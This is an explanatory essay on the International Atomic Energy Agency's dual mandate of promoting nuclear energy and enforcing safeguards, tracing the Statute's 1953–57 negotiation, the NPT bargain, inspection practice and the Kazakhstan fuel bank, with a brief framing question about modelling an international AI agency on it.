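# The IAEA's dual mandate: promoting nuclear energy while policing its misuse, and whether an AI agency should copy it

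## What the IAEA is and what its two jobs are

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not use it to make weapons. Governments set it up in 1957 as an autonomous body linked to the United Nations, with headquarters in Vienna. The IAEA says it has about 2,560 staff from more than 100 countries. Most news about it concerns its inspectors, lately mainly in Iran, but five of its six departments do other work, in areas such as nuclear power, the use of radiation in medicine and farming, and safety.

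Both jobs come from Article II of the Agency's founding treaty, the IAEA Statute. The article's first sentence commits the Agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The second requires it to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance "to further any military purpose". Together, these two jobs are usually called the dual mandate.

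The second sentence of Article II binds the Agency as much as the first, although a U.S. Department of Energy (2021) booklet on safeguards (the accounting, inspections and monitoring the IAEA uses for its checks) describes promotion as the Agency's fundamental objective and safeguards as something it is "also authorized" to run. The second sentence covers only help that comes from the Agency or through it. A country that built a reactor by itself, or bought one directly from the United States or the Soviet Union, had no obligation under Article II to accept inspections. The Agency could inspect such a reactor only if the government or the parties to the sale asked it to. Today's much wider inspection system rests mostly on a later treaty, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

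### Who decides and who does the work

Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The Conference approves the budget, elects most of the Board of Governors and confirms the choice of Director General. Beyond that, it can mostly only discuss and recommend. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, while decisions about money, amendments to the Statute and the suspension of a member need two thirds.

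The Board, which governs the agency, has 35 seats and meets about five times a year, according to the Union of International Associations' *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members as the "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", either in the world or in their region. The 2025–26 list in the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) includes the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by regional quota for two-year terms, and they cannot run for the same kind of seat again immediately. A country with a large nuclear industry can therefore expect to sit on the Board more or less permanently, while a country that mainly receives help can expect to serve only from time to time.

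Developing countries have disputed this since before the Agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a 2026 study by Noah Mayhew of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, traces the Board's growth from 23 to 35 seats and the quarrels over which regions should get them. Twelve member states belong to no regional group and therefore cannot serve on the Board.

The Board appoints the Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, for four years and controls his work. He hires and runs the staff, known as the Secretariat, who may not take instructions from any government. Governments still watch the appointments closely. In early December 2026, Grossi defended the choice of a Russian nuclear regulator, whom Ukraine has sanctioned, for one of the Agency's top jobs, according to *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026).

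The IAEA's Secretariat divides the two halves of the mandate between separate departments, each with its own deputy director general. The Department of Safeguards sends out inspectors, who do work such as sealing drums of uranium. The Department of Technical Cooperation runs the programme that provides member states, most of them developing countries, with training, expert advice and equipment such as radiotherapy machines for hospitals. Only the Director General and the Board oversee both.

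### Why the same plants can serve power and bombs

The second sentence of Article II requires the IAEA to ensure, so far as it is able, that its assistance is not used for military purposes. This is hard to do because two steps in making and recycling nuclear fuel, enrichment and reprocessing, can also produce material for weapons.

The first is enrichment. Only about seven in a thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in most power reactors or in a bomb. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment plants raise the uranium-235 share, today usually with fast-spinning centrifuges. Most reactor fuel is low-enriched uranium (LEU, under 20% uranium-235), typically at 3 to 5%. Uranium at 20% or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons designers prefer about 90%.

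The gap between reactor fuel and bomb material is smaller than those percentages suggest. In a simplified case, a plant starts with a thousand atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and loses none of the seven. It must remove about 844 of the 993 uranium-238 atoms to reach 4.5%, but only about 148 more to reach 90%. Measured in separative work, the unit engineers use for enrichment effort, roughly three quarters of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done by the time the material is ordinary reactor fuel. At 60%, only about five uranium-238 atoms remain alongside the seven of uranium-235. This is why governments are so alarmed by the IAEA's estimate, reported in Kelly (2026), *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

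The second step is reprocessing. Inside a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and becomes plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel in acid and separates the plutonium from the uranium and the waste. That plutonium can be used in new reactor fuel or in the core of a bomb. For projects under Agency safeguards, Article XII of the IAEA's Statute allows the Agency to approve the method of reprocessing and to require the owner to deposit surplus plutonium with it, so that no stockpile builds up.

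A reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium (LEU) is less of a weapons concern on its own. If a state buys its fuel abroad and sends the spent fuel back, it has electricity but no ready route to a weapon. A state with its own enrichment or reprocessing plant can make the explosive material, and keeping the plant peaceful depends on a decision that a later government could reverse.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

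The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, deals with that problem through a trade. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. Two of the treaty's articles set the rules for civilian nuclear technology (text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs).

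Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each party without nuclear weapons accepts IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. This is a far larger job than the Agency had in 1957. The same article forbids any party to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for making it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply to the material.

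The other half, Article IV, preserves an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided the state keeps its promise not to seek weapons. All parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so must cooperate in spreading peaceful uses, with the needs of developing regions in mind. A state that opens its nuclear industry to inspectors may therefore expect help with that industry in return.

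The obligations in Article III are firmer than those in Article IV. Article III names an inspector, defines the scope of safeguards and sets deadlines. Talks on a safeguards agreement had to start within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreement had to take effect within 18 months of the start of talks. Article IV sets no amounts or dates, and nobody is responsible for certifying that a rich country has cooperated enough. It does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, so governments still argue over whether the "inalienable right" covers them. Article III also protects Article IV by requiring safeguards to avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of the parties, which gives a legal argument to any state that finds inspections too intrusive.

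The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, argues in a fact sheet that inspection is also part of the benefit, because safeguards let a state use its right to nuclear energy without its neighbours suspecting a weapons programme. That holds as long as the neighbours trust the inspectors to find any such programme.

### What an inspector checks

A comprehensive safeguards agreement puts all of a state's nuclear material under safeguards. The government first declares what material it has and where. It also hands over the design of each nuclear plant, starting as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors visit to confirm that the first declaration is right and that each plant matches its design, since an extra pipe or a room missing from the drawings could let material leave unseen.

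Routine inspections follow. Suppose a fuel factory began the year with 10 tonnes of LEU, received 40 and shipped 38. It should hold 12. The inspector compares the factory's books with the government's reports to the IAEA, then counts, weighs and samples the material on site. A shortfall that the operator cannot explain may mean diversion, the taking of declared material for weapons or for unknown purposes. Because inspectors cannot be there all year, the IAEA also puts tamper-proof seals on containers and installs cameras, some of which transmit data to it remotely. Inspectors also wipe surfaces to collect particles, which can reveal enrichment above the level the operator declared. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and used nearly 1,400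 cameras and more than 24,000 seals.

Routine IAEA inspections are poorly suited to finding nuclear activity that a state has not declared. The IAEA's overview of safeguards explains that routine inspectors under a comprehensive agreement may go only to "strategic points", the places through which declared material is expected to flow. Accurate records at one site therefore prove little about whether the state has a secret centrifuge hall elsewhere. The Agency can ask for a special inspection at other locations if it finds the state's information inadequate, but this is an exceptional step that openly expresses doubt about the state.

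The Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to a safeguards agreement, addresses that gap. The Board approved the model text in 1997, after the discovery that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors. A state that signs must give information about its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, including research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They may also take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. If a state with a comprehensive agreement signs, the IAEA requires it to accept the whole model text.

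By 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024. The protocol is the stronger instrument, but even with one in force, the IAEA takes years to reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It draws this conclusion only for states where it has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the IAEA had drawn it for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that have both a safeguards agreement and a protocol in force.

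All this applies to states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which they choose the civilian sites that the IAEA may inspect. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, have agreements that cover only particular items or facilities. This inequality is part of the bargain, and it is one reason many other states value Article IV so highly.

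### When a state breaks the rules

The Agency cannot force a state to comply. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, and the Board must inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes the latest case. Iran stopped cooperating after the Israeli and US strikes of June 2025 and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites; its ambassador said that safe access was "materially impossible". On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions. Action is unlikely this time because Russia and China can veto it.

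The Agency has only modest powers to punish violations on its own authority. The General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's rights as a member. The Board can cut off the Agency's assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. The two jobs are connected here because nuclear help is nearly the only thing of value that the policing side can take away.

People have argued for decades over whether one agency should do both jobs, and much of the argument is about how each job affected the other. Promotion may have weakened the policing, either because an agency that wanted its members to build reactors was slow to suspect them or because its help reached states that wanted bombs. It may also have persuaded developing countries, which hold most of the votes in the General Conference, to accept inspectors they would otherwise have refused. These questions now matter outside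 the nuclear field because several proposals for an international AI agency use the IAEA as their model. Those proposals also raise the question of whether one body should both share the benefits of AI and restrain its dangerous development.

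## How promotion was written into the Statute, 1953 to 1957

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had launched a large public power scheme in Tennessee, produced the American government's first plan for nuclear energy. The committee concluded that inspection would not be an adequate safeguard while national governments owned the plants. It recommended an international authority that would own or run every activity leading to bomb material, including all reactors except those it classed as not dangerous.

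Bernard Baruch, an adviser to President Truman, presented a version of this to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would have encouraged peaceful uses and prevented military ones, so the idea of giving one body both jobs is older than the IAEA. Unlike the IAEA, the Authority would have owned or managed the dangerous plants itself. Baruch also wanted it to punish violators, with no state able to veto the penalty. The United States would have kept its bombs until the Authority was working.

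The Soviet government wanted the opposite order. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. In June 1947 Soviet negotiators offered a fuller scheme, in which governments would keep their own nuclear industries and let international inspectors visit them. Elisabeth Roehrlich's *Negotiating Verification* (2018) notes that Western governments dismissed this as inadequate because inspectors would not find secret plants. Twenty years later the NPT relied on much the same method. David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) points out the large difference that the Soviet scheme's inspections would have covered the United States and the Soviet Union as well. Stalin might not have kept to the scheme, since he was secretly building a bomb at the time.

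While these talks continued, the United States tried to keep its atomic technology secret. The McMahon Act of 1946 barred it from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed. Together with Britain and Canada, it also bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union tested a bomb anyway in August 1949, and Britain followed in October 1952. By then American companies had begun to worry that British and Canadian firms would take the market for civilian reactors.

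### Eisenhower's offer

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and Stalin died in March. A panel led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had urged the American government to speak frankly to the public about the arms race, but the first drafts of a speech described little except catastrophe. In September Eisenhower had a more hopeful idea, that the nuclear powers could give part of their bomb material to a common pool for peaceful use.

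Eisenhower put this proposal to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in the speech that launched the "Atoms for Peace" programme. Governments with nuclear stockpiles, necessarily including the Soviet Union, would hand over uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) to an international agency. The agency would store and guard the material and find ways to allocate it, above all to provide electricity in parts of the world that were short of power. The transfer itself was supposed to serve as arms control, because material used in power stations would not be available for bombs. Eisenhower therefore thought the scheme could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection.

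Roehrlich stresses how odd it looks now that the speech that led to the world's best-known nuclear inspectorate did not propose inspecting national programmes. The US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* calls the need for safeguards "at least implicit" in any plan to move material out of military use. But it was written in October 1956, after months of argument about safeguards, and Eisenhower's own remark about inspection suggests that he hoped to avoid the subject.

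The same officials were frank about the speech's Cold War purpose. It helped to counter successful Soviet propaganda for a ban on nuclear weapons and won the United States unusual goodwill abroad. They also saw in it a sincere American wish to improve other people's lives, and the two motives are compatible. Later events make the disarmament motive harder to believe. Fischer puts the American arsenal at 1,200 warheads in 1952 and 18,700 in 1960. He concludes that no technical device, the pool included, could shrink the stockpiles until both governments had decided to shrink them. He had helped to negotiate the Statute and then worked for the Agency until 1981, so he had no obvious reason to be harsh about its origins.

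Eisenhower had consulted only a few advisers. At the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, only the chairman, Lewis Strauss, knew of the plan. The State Department began to think seriously about how recipients might misuse the material only after the speech, when the Soviet foreign minister forced it to.

### Molotov's objection

On 19 March 1954 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, gave the Soviet ambassador an outline of the proposed agency, which would receive, store and allocate nuclear material and spread information and technical services. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, replied on 27 April. Most of his reply repeated the demand that governments first renounce nuclear weapons. He also argued that the contributions of material would be too small to slow the making of bombs. Worse, he said, any reactor producing electricity on an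 industrial scale would also produce weapons material, so an agency that spread reactors would add to the world's supply.

Dulles had not grasped this. Gerard Smith, then a State Department official, recalled much later that he had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed. Smith admitted that when Soviet diplomats asked how the Americans proposed to stop the spread of weapons material, the best reply they had was that "ways could be found".

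Dulles answered on 1 May that the plan had never been meant to control atomic weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a speech about drawing down stockpiles. He added that the United States would go ahead with or without the Soviet Union. In July the State Department assured the Soviet government that ways could be devised to stop diversion from power reactors, though nobody had yet worked out the techniques.

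Without Soviet material, the pool made little sense to the Americans either, because it would reduce only their own side's stocks. On 5 November Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the UN, suggested that the agency might instead be a clearing house, arranging transfers between countries without holding the material itself. The negotiators later put the pool back, in Article IX of the Statute, although the Agency did not open a bank of nuclear material until 2019. At the end of November the Soviet government dropped its demand that a ban on using nuclear weapons come first. On 4 December 1954 the General Assembly unanimously endorsed creating the agency.

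### Eight states, then twelve

The United States had already started drafting the Statute with friendly governments. In early 1955 it was working on the text in Washington with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The last five were included because they produced uranium. The group planned to finish the text and set up the agency before inviting anyone else.

Its draft described something like a trading company that would buy and resell nuclear fuel and equipment, with a "General Manager" at its head and a board of 16 states. Members would be obliged only to pay their share of the running costs. They would have to accept the agency's inspectors only if they accepted its help. This arrangement, the central feature of the final Statute, was in place before any developing country had joined the talks.

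The Soviet Union agreed to take part on 18 July 1955 and promised the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235. According to David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Soviet leaders changed their position because they saw a chance to gain political influence and scientific contact with the West, and because they did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy worldwide. They expected to compete as well as cooperate inside the agency.

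Once they had joined, the details of safeguards still had to be worked out. In late August 1955 scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada and Czechoslovakia met privately in Geneva. The American delegation proposed mixing radioactive tracers into nuclear fuel so that inspectors could follow it, an idea that, according to Roehrlich, its members had drafted at short notice in a hotel room. The proposal came to nothing, but an argument by the chief American delegate, the physicist Isidor Rabi, lasted. He said that a country asking for a kilogram of enriched material would be making a contract, not opening itself to thorough supervision, and that inspection would apply only "to what has been contracted for". In his view this kept politics out of the matter.

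Rabi's contract would bind only countries that wanted something from the agency, but in 1955 that seemed likely to include nearly all of them. Just before the private talks, some 1,500 delegates had attended a UN conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy, the largest scientific gathering held until then. Its president, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, predicted that scientists would learn to control nuclear fusion within two decades. Governments started research programmes after the conference. Fischer describes a general expectation that member states would eagerly turn to the new agency for scarce uranium and the latest technology.

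Some American officials were less comfortable. One task force estimated that monitoring a single chemical plant of moderate size would take 40 full-time inspectors. The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, whom Fischer quotes, wrote of promotion and control that "the success of the one tended to hurt the cause of the other". John Hall, who headed the Commission's international division, asked whether the United States should abandon Atoms for Peace. He decided it should not, partly because Eisenhower would lose face and partly because other suppliers, less worried about bombs, would take over the business. The argument about other suppliers prevailed. It relies on the assumption that nuclear technology was going to spread in any case, which Fischer accepts. Critics of Atoms for Peace have replied that the programme itself spread the industry that bombs require.

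The drafting group grew to twelve when the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined it for talks in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. The newcomers changed the politics more than the structure. The developing countries wanted an agency tied closely to the United Nations, where they had votes. The Soviet government preferred that it answer to the Security Council, where it had a veto. Western governments wanted more distance from the UN, partly to keep quarrels over colonialism and South Africa out of the agency and partly to stop developing countries from voting themselves too much technical aid. The group settled on an agency that would report to the General Assembly every year and to the Security Council when security was at stake. India devised the formula that still shapes the Board's membership. On safeguards, the United States replaced the vague wording of 1955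 with detailed rules copied from its existing agreements to sell or lend nuclear material to individual countries.

### India's case against the inspectors

India led the resistance to those rules, and Bhabha spoke for it. Bernhard Bechhoefer and Eric Stein, who had both worked on the American side of the talks, set out the Indian position in detail in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) and list three reservations.

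India's broadest demand was that each agreement between the Agency and a state should determine which safeguards applied, even if they were weaker than those in the Statute. India also wanted inspectors to account only for the fissile material that the Agency had supplied. That would have left out natural uranium and, more importantly, the plutonium that a reactor makes from it. India had a direct interest in this because it planned to run its CIRUS research reactor on natural uranium. Bhabha argued that safeguards on natural uranium would favour countries with their own mines, because they would never need to ask the Agency for uranium. France, still resentful of American efforts to keep it from building a bomb, sided with India on this point.

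The fiercest dispute was over plutonium. Under the twelve-state draft, the Agency could require a state to deposit any plutonium it had separated beyond what its reactors needed. Bhabha objected that "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the Board, would then control the economic future of every country they helped. He also objected to safeguards that followed the material from one generation to the next. Uranium from the Agency would produce plutonium that would fuel another reactor, so a country that accepted help once would never be free of inspectors.

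American negotiators replied that plutonium had few civilian uses in 1956. If states could keep whatever they separated, stocks with no peaceful purpose would build up in many parts of the world, ready for use in weapons. They were right on the technical point, but India's complaint about fairness was also justified. Bechhoefer and Stein expected that the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union would probably not apply to the Agency for help in the foreseeable future. Inspections that came only with help would therefore miss the countries that had nuclear weapons and fall mostly on poor countries that did not.

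Delegates also disagreed about the meaning of "military purpose". France wanted to define it narrowly, as the use of nuclear explosions or radioactive poisons, which would have let a state run a submarine on Agency fuel. The Indian delegate suggested that a state with any military programme should get no Agency help. Even if inspectors tracked every gram of uranium the Agency supplied, he reasoned, the supply would free an equal amount of the state's own uranium for bombs. The conference left the term undefined and passed the problem to the Board.

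The Soviet position moved back and forth. In 1954 Molotov cited the danger of diversion to argue against the whole plan. In October 1955 his government asked for a strong control system with inspectors, provided that it respected sovereignty. A year later the Soviet delegate, Georgy Zaroubin, told the conference in New York that the proposed inspections infringed the sovereignty of the countries receiving help. He said a promise of peaceful use and regular reports would be enough unless nuclear weapons were banned and the suppliers accepted inspection too. His government still accepted the text. Supporting India probably improved its standing with developing countries at little risk to the American rules, which had enough votes to pass.

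By this stage the main division was no longer between the two Cold War camps. In a 2023 talk, summarised in VCDNP's *Inspectors for Peace* (2023), Roehrlich said that in the negotiations as a whole, the conflict between North and South was even sharper than the one between East and West.

### The conference in New York

Eighty-two states took part in the conference on the Statute, which opened at UN headquarters on 20 September 1956. The People's Republic of China, East Germany and North Korea were absent because the United States had invited only members of the UN and its specialised agencies. The twelve drafters had written the conference rules, which favoured their text. Any amendment needed a two-thirds majority, and delegations had only until 2 October to propose one.

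Safeguards took up about half the debates. The French and Swiss delegations eventually found a compromise on plutonium. A state could keep, under continuing safeguards, as much as it could use for research or in reactors that it already had or was building. It would deposit the rest with the Agency, which would have to return it promptly when the state had a use for it. Natural uranium stayed under safeguards. Bechhoefer and Stein called the solution ingenious, but observed that with the technology of the day states could use very little plutonium in this way and would still have to deposit most of it. Bhabha's gain was therefore mainly one of principle. India had also secured, in Washington, a phrase limiting the Agency's rights to whatever was "relevant to the project or arrangement" in question.

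The most important amendment attracted little attention. Article III.A.5 of the draft let the Agency apply safeguards to its own projects and, at the parties' request, to deals between others. Thailand, which Fischer believes was prompted by the United States, proposed that any state could also ask for safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. Several delegations thought this naive and doubted that any government would volunteer for inspection, but the conference accepted the amendment. A committee tidying up the text late one night decided not to add a rule for recovering the cost of these inspections because they seemed so unlikely.

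Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had negotiated for France, writes in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977) that 81 states adopted the Statute on 23 October 1956. Seventy signed it three days later, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

### Inspection as a condition of help

Article III of the finished Statute lists seven functions. The first four promote nuclear energy: supporting research, providing materials and equipment, exchanging information, and exchanging and training scientists. Poland suggested adding training. The fifth is safeguards, the sixth is safety standards, and the seventh is the power to acquire facilities. The list does not name technical assistance, which soon became the Agency's main form of help. It began as a full programme in 1959, based on the general wording about developing countries and training.

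Article III.A.5 lets the Agency inspect what it has helped to provide, a transaction between other parties who ask it to, or the activities of a state that volunteers. Under Article XI, any agreement for an Agency project must contain a promise of peaceful use and the relevant safeguards, and Bechhoefer and Stein concluded that the Agency had no power to waive them. Besides its controls on reprocessing, Article XII lets the Agency approve plant designs, demand records and reports, and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data" as needed to account for the material. On paper, these powers go beyond those of routine inspectors under today's comprehensive agreements, but they applied only to the project.

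Suppose a government in 1958 obtained one research reactor through the Agency, bought a second from an American company and built a third itself. The Agency's inspectors could examine the first in detail. American inspectors would inspect the second under a bilateral agreement, unless the two governments asked the Agency to take over. Nobody would inspect the third. If the second reactor had come from the Soviet Union instead, the buyer would have had to promise peaceful use and return the spent fuel, but not to admit inspectors.

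The original design therefore depended on promotion. The Agency could inspect more only by supplying more, and a country that wanted no inspectors could look elsewhere for help. The negotiators were betting that the Agency's help would be too valuable to refuse. Before the Agency opened, Bechhoefer and Stein noticed that power plants could not start until the safeguards were ready, but that nobody could work out the safeguards without knowing what kind of plants would be built.

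The bet failed because members of the US Congress preferred to supply countries directly, so that they could choose the recipients and apply American safeguards, and few Agency projects ever involved much nuclear material. The Agency also soon decided that its technical assistance (training courses, experts and equipment) did not count as "Agency projects" and so did not require safeguards, which removed inspection from most of the help it gave. In the 1960s its inspectors got most of their work from the second route in Article III.A.5, when the parties to a bilateral deal asked the Agency to apply the safeguards in their agreement.

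The NPT reversed the order of help and inspections in 1970. A state without nuclear weapons now owed the Agency inspections because it had promised not to build a bomb, and it could expect help in return. Inspectors could cover a whole country even if it had never asked the Agency for a reactor, uranium or training. The drafters of the 1957 Statute had not planned for this, but it did not need rewriting. Fischer traces the Agency's authority to carry out these inspections to the clause that Thailand had proposed. That clause also covers the civilian sites that the nuclear powers later volunteered for inspection, which the older wording about deals between parties would not have covered.

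## The bank of nuclear material that was planned in 1957 and opened in 2019

The drafters of the IAEA Statute designed both halves of the mandate to depend on the pool of nuclear material that Eisenhower had proposed in 1953. Under Article IX, members may volunteer enriched uranium, plutonium, natural uranium or thorium, and they tell the Agency how much they will provide and in what form. A member may keep its enriched uranium and plutonium in its own stores until the Agency calls for them.

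A government that wants material applies for an Agency project. If the Board approves it, the government signs an agreement that includes safeguards, and the Agency tells a supplier to deliver "without delay". Under Article IX, suppliers cannot choose which project will use their material or require the Agency to keep it apart from other members' contributions. Members of the US Congress who wanted to choose the recipients therefore had a good reason to prefer direct sales.

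Article IX also makes the Agency responsible for protecting the nuclear material it holds against bad weather, theft, sabotage and seizure by force. The Agency must spread its stocks so that no one country or region holds a large amount. The drafters evidently pictured a big international stockpile.

### Offers without customers

Several states promised the IAEA nuclear material at its first General Conference in 1957. On 11 May 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed agreements to supply 5,000 kg, 50 kg and 20 kg of uranium-235 respectively, mostly as uranium enriched to no more than 20%. The United States also agreed to match whatever other members supplied before July 1960. According to the IAEA's 1959 article *Supply of Nuclear Materials*, the agreements set the terms on which the three governments would release material when the Agency asked for it, but opened no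 new sources.

Japan had made the first request on 23 September 1958, for three tonnes of natural uranium metal for JRR-3, a 10-megawatt research reactor at Tokai. The Board invited tenders, and Canada offered the uranium free. The Agency had little to handle under the contracts, which the IAEA's *Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency’s Supply of Uranium to Japan* (1959) reproduces. Canada would transfer ownership to the Agency, which would sell the uranium to Japan for $35.50 a kilogram, and Japan would collect it in Canada within four days of receiving the documents. The Agency stood to receive between $106,500 and $113,600 for the uranium, having paid only for testing and handling.

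Fischer points out that Japan could easily have bought natural uranium on the open market, and that it asked for only half of what the reactor needed. Japanese officials made it clear that they wanted to set the Agency's procedures in motion. The request worked as a test of safeguards. Japan promised to use the uranium, and any plutonium made from it, only for peaceful purposes, and in January 1959 the Board approved inspection arrangements for the reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. But Japan waited six months from its request to a signed contract, which made this a less attractive way to buy fuel. Finland and Austria later asked for fuel for research reactors, also in small amounts.

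Larger buyers went elsewhere, partly because the United States was courting them. In November 1958 it signed an agreement with EURATOM, the nuclear organisation of the six European Community states, with the joint aim of building 1,000 megawatts of nuclear power plants by the end of 1963. EURATOM itself would inspect the American material. Robert McKinney, the American governor on the IAEA's Board, had warned Washington that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Eisenhower and the State Department went ahead because they wanted a stronger Western Europe with West Germany firmly inside it, and an anonymous contribution to an international pool could not have given them that kind of influence.

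Buyers often preferred direct deals as well. In the 1960s the United States began to insist that IAEA inspectors replace its own in the countries it supplied, and every partner except Japan at first objected strenuously. According to Fischer, they were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and feared that the Agency might send nationals of hostile states.

Uranium also turned out to be plentiful. By 1959 the Agency knew that world reserves were larger than people had believed a few years earlier. It argued that a pool was still useful, because the deposits were unevenly spread and few countries could process uranium into fuel. That was a fair point about enriched uranium, but the few countries able to enrich it preferred to sell it directly. The glut later became severe, and between the start of 1980 and 1981 the price of uranium oxide fell from about $40 a pound to $25 or less.

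Governments kept returning to the idea of a pool. Yugoslavia proposed one at the General Conference in 1976, and a US law of 1978 authorised steps towards an international authority that would guarantee fuel supplies. Neither led to a stock of uranium held by the Agency.

### Warren Buffett's $50 million

The revival had a different purpose from the original plan. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, called for new arrangements that would assure countries of reactor fuel with as few new enrichment and reprocessing plants as possible. About a dozen proposals followed over the next four years. Tariq Rauf coordinated the Agency's work on them until 2012, and much of what follows comes from Rauf (2015).

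In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group led by the former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner, offered the Agency $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to create a stock of low-enriched uranium (LEU) that the Agency would own. The offer depended on the Agency raising another $100 million elsewhere. By May 2009 it had done so, with pledges of $49.5 million from the United States, €25 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. Buffett and the American government provided about two thirds of the money. None of it came from the regular budget, which members are legally bound to fund.

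The Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, had offered to host it, and the Agency chose the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the eastern city of Öskemen. Kazakhstan and the Agency signed the ten-year host agreement in August 2015, after nearly three and a half years of negotiation. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Buffett sent a message to the ceremony calling himself a patient investor but noting that he was 84. Kazakhstan leases the store to the Agency for one euro a year.

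The Agency had originally expected to open the bank by the end of 2014. Rauf blames the delays partly on inexperience on both sides, but he criticizes the management more harshly. The external auditor had warned in 2011 that the project posed high risks to the Agency. Even so, Rauf writes, the Secretariat gave the Board no detailed financial plan and cited confidentiality when members asked questions, while donors failed to insist on answers. Rauf had left the Agency by then and was judging his successors, but the Board had asked for such a plan in 2010.

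In 2018 the Agency signed contracts to buy low-enriched uranium from Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, and Orano of France. The Astana Times' *IAEA purchases low-enriched uranium for LEU Bank in Kazakhstan* called the purchase the Agency's largest since its foundation. The first 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019, the date the IAEA gives for the bank's opening, and the other 28 arrived on 10 December.

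The usual figure for the total cost is $150 million. In 2015 the Agency expected that sum to pay for the uranium and the first ten years of operation. When the bank opened, the nuclear news service NucNet reported that the money would cover 20 years. Uranium and enrichment had become cheaper in the meantime, which probably explains the difference.

### How a country would draw on it

If a supplier stops delivering fuel for a country's nuclear power plant, the country must first try to buy low-enriched uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means. It can turn to the bank only if all of these fail.

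The state must then have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and be complying with it. The Agency must have concluded in its latest annual safeguards report that none of the state's declared material was diverted, and the Board must have no open safeguards issue concerning the state. These rules exclude India, Pakistan and Israel, which have no comprehensive agreement, and Iran, whose case is before the Board. The fuel bank therefore makes help depend more on a state's conduct than the 1957 Statute did, which applied safeguards to single projects.

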